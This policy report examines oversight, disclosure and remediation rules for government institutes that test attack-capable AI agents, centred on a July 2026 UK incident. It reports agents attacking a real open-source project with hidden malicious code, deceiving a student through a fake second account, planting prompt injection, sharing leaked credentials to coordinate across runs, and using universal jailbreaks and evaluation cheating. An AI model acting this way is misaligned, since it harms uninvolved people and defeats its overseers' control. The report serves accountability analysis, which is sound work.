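# Accountability rules for government institutes that test attack-capable AI agents

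## What government AI institutes test, and what can go wrong

Government AI institutes test advanced AI models, mainly to learn whether the models could help someone do serious harm. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of their tests involve AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line or a web browser to pursue a task over many steps. In an offensive agent test, an institute has an agent try to break into computer systems and measures how far it gets.

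All the targets in such a test should be simulated. But in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, agents in one UK test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The incident made urgent three questions that had seemed remote: who oversees a government body that runs these tests, how soon it must tell people when one goes wrong, and who repairs the harm.

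### The institutes and their legal standing

The UK government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, initially within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out the original terms. The institute's mission was to keep rapid advances in AI from taking the country by surprise, mainly through testing. DSIT stated that the institute "is not a regulator", does not certify any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

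Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) linked the new name to risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, and left questions of bias and free speech to other teams. He also wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. The minister was thus adjusting the institute's remit by instruction, without an Act of Parliament.

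Ministers can also move the institute between departments. On 22 July 2026, in the same month as the incident, the government broke up DSIT and transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Speaking as AI minister, Narayan said AISI had over a hundred technical staff (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

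AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI relies on the goodwill of the leading developers and that only legislation could change this. That goodwill proved fragile in autumn 2026, when access to new American models stopped for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold them back. This dependence also affects accountability, because an institute that needs developers' cooperation has a reason to consider their interests when it decides what to publish about their models, even if nobody asks it to.

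The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the center would stay inside NIST. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the US administration's term for AI in general, regardless of how capable a system is. The new name matches the wording of Executive Order 14434 of 29 September 2026, which also led NASA to revise its public explainer, Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024, updated 2026).

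NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page describes the US centre's current remit. The centre is industry's main point of contact with the federal government on testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, including for hidden backdoors, and is responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Like AISI, the centre has no regulatory powers or right of access to models in its published remit, and it is also expected to promote the industry whose products it tests.

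Similar bodies exist in other countries, and many of them cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the UK and the European Commission tried out methods for testing agents, with the aim of developing common ones. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. Such a network can spread good practice among its members, but an outsider harmed by a member's test would have to turn to that member's own government.

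### How an offensive agent test runs

A test starts with a model, which the developer may supply before its public release. A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, testers add software, usually called a scaffold, that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. For example, the model might output a request to scan a network for other machines. The scaffold runs the scan and returns the results, which the model uses to generate its next request. The loop continues until the agent completes the task, stops without finishing, or uses up its budget.

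The risk depends greatly on how real the tools are. For the fraud and leakage part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues used wholly synthetic tools, which imitate actions without performing them. When an agent "sends" an email, for example, no email goes out. This made the tests somewhat less realistic but protected against unplanned effects on the world. Hacking ability is harder to test with synthetic tools, because an attacker's skill lies largely in coping with how real software responds.

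Testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network that serves as the target. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), uses two: a corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps, and an industrial control system, where it takes seven. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network, as if someone had already got in with a stolen password, and tries to complete the attack. Each step tends to depend on earlier ones, so the exercise tests persistence and planning as well as technical knowledge. AISI also sets shorter "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the agent has to find a piece of text hidden behind a security flaw.

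The range sits inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep the agent away from all other systems. But the sandbox is itself a computer system, and the agent is being tested on its skill at breaking into and out of computer systems, a problem that no design fully removes. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a benchmark of whether agents can break out of one common type of sandbox. In April it described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

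Testers score an agent on a range by counting the steps it completes, and they repeat the attempt because results vary from run to run. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges, finishing the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial system in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate network in three of ten.

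An agent's score depends heavily on how much computing power it can use. When the AI Security Institute compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, performance rose log-linearly with the computing power available to each model during the attack, so each doubling produced roughly the same further gain. The researchers saw no plateau. Testers who want an accurate measure of ability therefore have good reason to allow long, expensive runs, but longer runs let the agent take more actions, which humans then have to monitor.

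Finally, testers need the logs. The full record of a run, called its trajectory, consists of the instructions, every tool call with its input and output, any reasoning the model wrote down, and the final answer. Testers need this record because a score can mislead. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a count of completed steps would not distinguish an agent that carried out the attack from one that found a way round it. The logs are also the main evidence of what an agent did to anyone outside the test. If testers read them only after a run ends, they will learn of an attack on an outsider only after it has happened.

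### Why testers switch off the filters

Developers commonly protect their models with cyber classifiers, filters that block a model from helping with attacks. Institutes often have these switched off when testing offensive agents, because a failed attack with the classifier on could mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the filter blocked it. DSIT's founding paper already separated evaluations of abilities that would help an attacker from evaluations of the strength of the safeguards.

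The unfiltered result matters because some people can get past filters. DSIT wrote in 2023 that existing safeguards could not stop determined misusers. In February 2026, AISI researchers published an automated technique for generating "universal jailbreaks", single methods that get a model past its safeguards on many different requests, and it worked against the best-defended systems. Filters that a developer runs on its own servers also do not protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found in mid-2026 that two leading open-weight models matched the attack ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This suggests that a closed model's unfiltered ability today is a fair guide to what will be freely available within the year.

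Testing without filters has two drawbacks. The unfiltered score describes a worst case and is a poor guide to what an ordinary customer could do with the product. More seriously, the test runs without one layer of protection, so the sandbox and the people watching it have to compensate.

### How fast attack ability is growing

The demands on the sandbox are rising quickly. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks attack ability with a "time horizon", the length of task, in human expert time, that a model can complete on its own with a given reliability. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with each attempt limited to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares this with an estimate of eight months made in November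 2025. The horizon would grow nearly sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with a little under threefold at the older one.

The February estimate should be treated with some caution because it comes from a narrow set of tasks that are becoming too easy for new models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both tested after the estimate, succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks. Help Net Security also quotes the institute's warning that the results do not show how models would perform against defended company networks. Still, *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, published by The Decoder, reports a similar figure from a separate study. The research firm Lyptus Research worked with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The difference between five months and six hardly matters for writing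 rules. At either rate, a sandbox that an institute approved in January may face a far more capable agent by December, so a one-off approval will not stay valid for long.

### Three problems that need different rules

An offensive agent test can leave an institute with three quite different problems, and discussion of the subject often runs them together.

An **unsanctioned action** is anything an agent does outside the scope its testers intended. Many such actions stay inside the sandbox, where they spoil a measurement but harm nobody. The concern here is those that reach an affected party, a person or organisation outside the test whom the agent contacts, attacks or exposes to risk. That party may not know that anything has happened. It needs a prompt warning and remediation, which covers removing whatever the agent left behind, restoring systems and compensating loss. The nearest existing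 model is penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its own systems under written rules of engagement that set what they may attack, how and when they may do it, and when they must stop. The comparison is imperfect because an affected party, unlike the client, has not agreed to the test.

A **zero-day** is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. An agent may find one while doing exactly what its testers wanted, for instance in an ordinary commercial program running on the test range. No one has been harmed at that point, but everyone who uses the program is exposed. An institute inside government could then be subject to either of two established practices. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), the finder tells the software's maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Under a vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), a government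 decides whether to disclose the flaw or keep it for intelligence or police use.

A **safeguard flaw** is a way of getting a model to do what its developer meant to prevent. The weakness is in the AI model itself, and the developer is the one who can act on it. Publishing the details would help other developers, but it would also show people how to misuse the model. In September 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's technical authority on cyber security, examined how far disclosure practices for software bugs could apply to safeguard flaws.

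Imprecise wording makes the confusion worse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI "identified dozens of vulnerabilities" through its tests of unreleased models, which could mean flaws in the models' safeguards or flaws in other people's software. The type of flaw determines who should have been told and how soon.

The three can also arise in a single run. Suppose an agent discovers a zero-day in a networking program on the range, uses it to leave the sandbox and breaks into a company's server. The company needs to know at once how the agent got in. But a full answer may reveal the zero-day before the program's maker has a fix, which would endanger everyone else who runs the program. And if the testers had to trick the model past its trained refusals before it would attack, a complete public account of the incident would include the trick.

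## The UK institute's incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing attacked and deceived people who were not involved in the test. The agents used internet access that AISI had given them on purpose, and none broke out of its sandbox to do this. The testers had not foreseen how some of the agents would use that access. The main public account is AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a post published on 4 August alongside a 35-page technical report. Journalists and security researchers have since added details, including the name of the student who spotted the most serious attack.

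### The test

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. According to Gooding in *UK Cyber Test*, both were versions of a range called "Doing Life", and the new one was harder. Each agent's sandbox was a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with standard penetration-testing tools, and the agent had to find a protected piece of data on the range. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

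The testers deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and left the internet connection open, and both choices mattered later. AISI wanted to give the agents the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and it expected them to need the internet to download tools.

AISI described open internet access as standard in its cyber testing and common among others who test frontier models. In the same post, it wrote that it already used fine-grained network controls "in all other evaluations". These statements can both be true if cyber testing was the exception, but AISI did not explain why it gave looser network rules to agents instructed to attack something than to agents doing other work.

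### What the agents did

The most serious run used Mythos 5, an invitation-only model that Anthropic offers for defensive security work. The agent searched the public internet for terms connected with the fictional network. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), a keyword led it to a project on GitHub, the site where programmers share and review code. It then found a second developer whose email domain matched an entry in its own network records. Both matches were coincidences, but the agent decided that the software was part of the exercise. It reasoned that if it could get malicious code into the project, an automatic update would carry that code to a machine inside the range.

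The agent therefore offered the project a working bug fix with malicious code hidden inside. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack, because the attacker reaches victims through software they already trust. The Hacker News notes that if the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have compromised anyone developing the program and anyone who later downloaded its installers. The attack could have affected many more people than the agent contacted.

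Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network-scanning program, and the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for open-source projects to improve his record. When he posted a public warning about the code, the agent denied that anything was wrong and rewrote the history of its changes. It also used a second account, posing as an engineer based in Germany, to say that an independent review had found the code clean.

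The agent planned this deception. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from the technical report that includes a summary of the agent's reasoning. The agent intended to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first, so that it would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Demir, who thought the agent was a human hacker, told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly.

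The agent also contacted people directly, sending five file transfers under invented names. Two had malicious contents, and the other three urged the maintainer to accept and release the change. Gooding reports that AISI could not establish whether the recipients had opened the transfers.

Some of the agent's messages were meant for other AI tools. It filed a bug report containing instructions hidden from human readers that an AI coding assistant might read and obey, a technique known as prompt injection. In a separate Mythos 5 run, an agent put malicious code into repositories that GitHub's automated systems process. The code ran in at least 53 containers, isolated environments operated by GitHub. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped from them or compromised GitHub's underlying systems.

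Agents in separate runs also began to cooperate. AISI had isolated the runs from each other, but all the agents could reach GitHub. One agent left an access credential for its account in a public place, and agents in other runs found it and took over the account. Agents then used a shared repository to leave instructions for one another. Sources differ on why the first agent exposed the credential. According to Gooding, it did so to let its own malicious code communicate, while iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) describes a deliberate leak to help other agents. The later messages were certainly deliberate, since they openly offered collaboration. When GitHub suspended the account, the agent appealed while posing as a human.

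In the one GPT-5.6 Sol run on the list, according to iTnews, the agent registered accounts with six internet service providers of various kinds, got past four checks meant to exclude bots, and used the accounts to put its attack tools on the public internet. The tools included a malicious server aimed at a known flaw in a target on the range. The way the agent had set up the server meant that no ordinary system would have contacted it. The agent did not deceive a maintainer in this run. Four Mythos 5 runs exposed attack tools in a similar way.

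### How far the numbers go

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. It attributed 17 to Mythos 5 and two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. It also published how many runs each of these two models had, so the rest can be calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
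| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds, compared with one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Runs are a better unit than actions here because, as AISI warned, the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Most were part of one sustained line of activity by a single agent.

Even the count of runs does not support a ranking of the two models. The Hacker News points out that AISI did not present the split as a comparison or show that it had tested the models under matching conditions. The nine runs also influenced each other, so they are not independent observations. An agent that found an existing GitHub account and a set of instructions could get out of bounds more easily than one that had to start from nothing. In addition, the two worst Mythos 5 runs had a faulty prompt.

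### From the first action to publication

The earliest unsanctioned activity dates from 25 July. AISI noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code it had offered on GitHub. They declared a security incident, ended every run and isolated the machines, all within an hour of the alert. AISI also suspended access across the organisation to four models: Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

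AISI responded quickly, within an hour of the alert, but the alert came late. The technical report's timeline of the most serious run covers 34.5 hours. AISI noticed the agent's use of Tor, which the agent was using to get round restrictions on GitHub. The fake identities and malicious code had not triggered an alert. An agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

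Over the following days AISI reviewed all 122 runs, a total of 212,840 messages, using automated scanning and expert reading. It notified GitHub and worked with it to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI published its account of the incident on 4 August, a week after the alert. OpenAI had already disclosed incidents in its own cyber tests on 21 July, and Anthropic had done the same on 30 July.

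### The causes AISI named

AISI first described how the agent persistently looked for ways to reach a hard goal. Some of these involved deceiving people, although nobody had told it to do so. AISI then listed several of its own decisions and mistakes.

The clearest mistake was that some agents on the harder range received the prompt for the easier one, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports. Gooding adds that in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the wrong prompt put the intended point of entry out of scope. An agent that obeyed it had no permitted way into the network. The system prompt may also have encouraged agents to keep trying. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes it as telling them not to give up if their first approach failed.

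The error probably contributed to the worst behaviour, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In some other runs, agents with the right instructions still went out of bounds, even though they could have solved the task as intended. AISI's post does not give the number of runs with each prompt, so readers cannot compare how often agents misbehaved with and without the error.

A second gap was that the prompts did not tell the agents which uses of the internet were forbidden, or that they must not deceive people. AISI explained that such instructions had not seemed necessary because the models' developers had trained them to behave acceptably. Schneier, a security technologist, read the prompt in the technical report's appendix and concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. If he is right, clearer rules are part of the remedy, but no prompt can list every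 harmful thing an agent might do online. AISI relied on the models' training to cover whatever the prompt omitted, and in these runs the training did not do so.

AISI also had no monitoring built to watch this evaluation as it ran. Ciaran Martin, the first chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, saw this as the failure common to the AISI incident and those at the companies. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", but he too thought that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Because a critic and a defender of the test agree on this point, the lack of monitoring is hard to defend as a choice that was reasonable at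 the time.

The last cause was AISI's earlier judgment, made with older models, that open internet access was an acceptable risk. AISI admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as capabilities advanced. OpenAI's disclosure, four days before the first unsanctioned action at AISI, had given it a recent reason to do so. The OpenAI agents had escaped containment, which is a different failure, but their case had already shown that a cyber test could reach real organisations.

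AISI wrote that it had not anticipated agents directing their internet access at real people, which surprised some outsiders. Willison called attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given that the testers had combined an open connection with disabled filters. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that talk of an AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind the incident. These critics have a good case about attacks on real systems, but sustained deception of a particular person was harder to predict. AISI wrote in its technical report that it had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity against a real person.

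### What limited the damage

People and organisations outside AISI provided most of the protection. Demir recognised the malicious code, ran it in his own isolated environment, and stood by his warning when two accounts contradicted him. The maintainer then rejected the change. GitHub's sign-up checks slowed the agent down, and GitHub suspended an account that agents were sharing.

AISI's sandbox kept the agents away from its other internal systems. However, none of the agents tried to break out or to attack AISI, so the incident offers little evidence about how well the sandbox would have withstood an attempt. AISI conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

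AISI said it found no evidence of real-world harm, but the incident placed small burdens on people who had not agreed to bear them. The agent briefly gained the ability to run commands inside Demir's isolated environment while he was testing its code. It obtained no credentials and got no further, but a less careful volunteer might have run the same code on an ordinary computer. AISI also does not know whether anyone opened the malicious files. Two strangers spent time and effort defending a project against a government test they did not know existed. AISI may not have had these burdens in mind when it wrote of harm.

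### The clean-up and the gaps in the public account

The remediation AISI has described consists mainly of working with GitHub to delete material the agents had left on the site and to notify the users they had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. GitHub told Reuters that it had suspended the fake personas. SC Media lists GitHub, the maintainer, Demir, Anthropic and OpenAI among those AISI informed. A reader's summary of the technical report, posted as a comment on Schneier's article, says AISI also brought in the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber coordination centre and AISI's American counterpart.

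AISI also promised tighter network controls, real-time monitoring and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. It described its security changes more fully in October. It said it would work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review.

The post gives the date of the alert and the time to containment, but not when AISI notified the maintainer, Demir or the recipients of the file transfers. The only timing it gives for a warning to outsiders is that AISI told GitHub before publishing. Demir learned from AISI that his opponent had been an AI agent, but Reuters does not report when. Someone who has received a malicious file needs to hear about it within hours, and a warning just before a public announcement may be too late to help.

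The post does not mention compensation or explain how an affected party could complain or ask for help. AISI did not identify who approved the open connection or who was responsible for reviewing that approval. iTnews notes that it also did not name the five other models. AISI referred Reuters to its report and declined to comment further, and it turned down interview requests from Scientific American.

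In AISI's favour, it chose to disclose the incident within a week, gave the number of runs for the two models involved, and admitted errors that outsiders could not easily have discovered. It also printed the prompt in an appendix, and Schneier contrasted this with the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Without the appendix, outsiders could not have examined the instructions that preceded the behaviour.

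### What one incident can establish

The July runs show that an agent in a government test can carry on a deceptive campaign against a real person for more than a day. They do not give a reliable estimate of how often this would happen, because ten runs out of 122 is a small number, the runs were not independent, and all of them came from one challenge. Several conditions also occurred together (open internet, no classifiers, a hard task and sometimes a wrong prompt), so the original record cannot show how much each contributed.

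It is also unclear whether the agent thought its targets were real people outside the exercise. Its reasoning included "GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. AISI called the evidence mixed. In November, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reported that, in AISI's simulated repeats, the behaviour occurred in more than one run and more than one model. The agent's belief made little difference to the people it targeted, since malicious code does the same damage either way.

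AISI stressed that the public cannot use these models in the configuration it tested, and that it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That is a good reason not to use the incident to predict how a commercial product will behave. It is much less reassuring about the institutes, because they deliberately choose such configurations. In August, AISI could not say whether anything similar had happened in its earlier tests. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for signs of it, and the audit was still under way.

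## Position one: the institute governs itself and publishes its failures

AISI currently sets the rules for its own offensive agent tests, answers to a minister, and publishes an account when a test goes badly wrong. The case for keeping this arrangement has to be pieced together from arguments that AISI and ministers have mostly made about developers and regulators rather than the institute.

### Expertise, speed and candour

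When DSIT founded AISI, it argued that governments needed to understand AI better before they could write effective rules for it. AISI exists to supply that understanding, so an outside overseer would have to learn much of the subject from the people it was overseeing. AISI has also argued that state-backed evaluators are uniquely able to use government information when they assess risks to national security. Some of that information is presumably secret, which would further narrow the choice of overseers.

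AISI's resources support this argument. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the government has backed AISI with £360 million, while its American counterpart was due to receive about US$10 million in 2026. AISI was also the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. If each test had to wait a month for outside approval, such findings could reach defenders too late to help much.

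One argument for self-governance is that models change faster than rules. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* favours letting regulators respond flexibly over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the AI Security Institute wrote that AI progress had overtaken several of the practices used to manage risk. It added that it would rather help the industry agree on good practice than impose requirements on developers. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a similar warning in December. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC advises that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. A detailed law from 2025 might be just as outdated.

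But AISI's own judgment about open internet access also went out of date. Rapid change is therefore a better reason to review decisions often, whoever makes them, than to have no outside rules, because some rules do not age quickly. For example, a duty to reapprove internet access whenever a more capable model arrives would not depend on any particular technology.

The third argument is that an organisation that expects a penalty has a reason to admit as little as possible. AISI, by contrast, volunteered that it had given some agents the wrong prompt, and wrote that it was being open about its mistakes "so others can learn and adjust". Schneier told Inside AI Policy (*Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026) that AISI's lessons for the future were "good" and that refusing to test such models would be "the stupidest thing to do".

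Other testers need the lessons. OpenAI described a case in which Irregular, a security firm that tests models for developers, mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The model attacked a real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular responded much as AISI had. It paused the evaluations and began remediation, and the affected parties were told.

It is less clear that frank reports change what other testers do. In October 2026, two months after AISI's report, agents in an evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) records three such events, none of which exposed private data. A few recurrences don't show that the reports were useless, since nobody can count the incidents they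 prevented. But AISI itself left its connection open in the few days after OpenAI's disclosure, and under self-governance nobody can make the readers of a report act on it.

### What AISI changed by October

The conduct of the AI Security Institute (AISI) since July is the best evidence for self-governance. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests while developers kept releasing new models, so the pause hindered its work. It announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it had finished the first phase of its security work and could resume most evaluations. Several of its teams had worked on the changes with support from the NCSC.

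AISI had promised in August to make three changes before restarting the riskiest tests, and in October it reported that it had made them all.

AISI committed to building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges and requiring a positive reason for any internet access. Much of the July activity ran through GitHub, which also hosts many of the tools a penetration tester might legitimately download. A filter that could only allow or block whole sites would either stop those downloads or leave the same route open. A better filter would let an agent download files but not open an account, post a comment or submit code. AISI also wants to keep its tests realistic, so someone still has to decide how much access each test justifies.

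The new live monitoring is meant to flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Software has to do most of it, because the July runs produced about 1,700 messages each, far more than staff could read live. If the system only raises flags, someone also has to respond to them, and the first unsanctioned action took place on a Saturday, when that would have depended on weekend cover. Automatic blocking avoids that delay but risks spoiling the test by stopping permitted attacks, since an attack on the range can look much like an attack on a real system.

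**Test design.** AISI now wants testers to assume that a capable model may exceed its remit, and to limit in advance how far it could go. It also promised to check that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Such checks would probably have caught the incorrect prompt in July, but they would not have stopped the agents that misbehaved with correct instructions, so the network controls and monitoring matter more. Schneier told Inside AI Policy that better prompts could not solve the problem "universally", because models misread context.

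The October post also describes work on how AISI makes decisions about risk during evaluations. This work relates more closely to the original failure, an error of judgment, than any of the three promises do. Whether the new process is better depends on who can refuse a test, what triggers a new decision, and whether the person deciding is independent of the team that wants the result.

The work was unfinished. AISI called it a first phase and could resume only "most" of its activity. The three changes did not include the audit of past evaluations or METR's independent review, and the three promises did not cover people outside the test. Tighter controls make another incident less likely, but they do not determine how quickly AISI would warn the next maintainer or who would pay for any damage.

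### The minister's statement of 7 September

Nearly five weeks after AISI published its report, the AI minister described the incidents to Parliament in a written statement, which does not allow MPs to question him on the spot. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) discussed AISI's case together with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and stressed that all of them had arisen in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. He claimed that existing good practice, as advised by the NCSC, together with comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents".

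This supports self-governance in one respect. If the remedies already existed, AISI could adopt them without waiting for Parliament to create new ones, and by October it reported that it had adopted many of them.

The claim also counts heavily against self-governance. The NCSC belongs to the same government as AISI, and AISI's own sandboxing guidelines recommended fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation. On 23 July, two days before the first unsanctioned action, the AI Security Institute (*International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026) announced that the international network of institutes had completed its first guidance on good practice. AISI therefore had enough advice and people able to understand it, but nothing that would make it apply the advice to this test. The claim weakens the argument from speed as well, because if existing practice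 would have stopped the July agents, a rule requiring that practice would not have been out of date.

The claim warrants caution because Narayan did not list the measures he had in mind, and the NCSC advice on AI agents that he cited came out in August, after the incident. He also applied the claim to very different events. Tighter network controls would plausibly have stopped AISI's agents from posting on GitHub, but near certainty is harder to justify in the case where, by his own account, an agent escaped its test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

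Narayan added that the organisations affected in each incident had met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards. He meant this as a warning that good defences are not always enough. It also matters for deciding who is responsible, because an organisation that already meets the standard can do little more to protect itself from a government test. In its August report, AISI had described standard cyber hygiene as the public's most effective response. That is reasonable advice about attackers in general, but AISI can prevent attacks by its own agents far more easily than their targets can.

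The statement announced no outside inquiry into AISI and no new duty on it. Narayan committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider whether existing cyber security frameworks should give clearer or stronger protection against autonomous systems. AISI was to provide evidence and expertise for that work. This is sensible given what it knows, but it means an organisation responsible for one of the incidents would help draw the lessons from them.

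### Access that others can withdraw

AISI depends on developers for access to their models, which gives ministers a practical reason to keep its duties light. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that AISI already had pre-release access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. A decision in Washington interrupted that access within three months.

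On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior official explained that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) says the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing, though the difference between a request and an order may not have mattered much to them. It says Anthropic restricted access to Mythos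 5.1 as a result of the order.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher attributes the change to private lobbying by Narayan. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office (*Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government.

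Heavier duties could put this access at risk. A developer that lends AISI an unreleased model with its filters off already risks a leak or an embarrassing finding. Outside inspectors and fixed publication dates would add to those risks, and the developer could decline to lend the model. This fear is plausible, but the autumn dispute is poor evidence for it. The American official's reason was unrelated to AISI's duties, and having light duties did not protect AISI's access.

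Some rules might even make developers more willing to cooperate. Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* reports that OpenAI would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access and what conditions should stop a test. A tester with strict, visible controls would more easily satisfy such a review. This gives the voluntary system a check from outside AISI, though an awkward one, because a developer could refuse internet access either out of concern for safety or to get a less alarming result.

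Dependence on AI companies might also lead the AI Security Institute (AISI) to soften what it publishes. AISI has described a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data and joint publications, as well as closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams, explained in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that its testers take the problems they find to the companies, which try to fix them and report back. Working this closely helps to improve safeguards, but it would also give AISI more to lose from a public dispute.

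The visible evidence so far points towards independence. Davies's team told reporters that it had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI named Mythos 5 as the source of almost all the unsanctioned actions in July. On 23 October, less than two weeks after reports that its access had returned, AISI published a further study of why that model had attempted the supply-chain attack. These examples cannot rule out softer treatment elsewhere, since readers would not know about any criticism AISI left out.

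### Who should judge the repair

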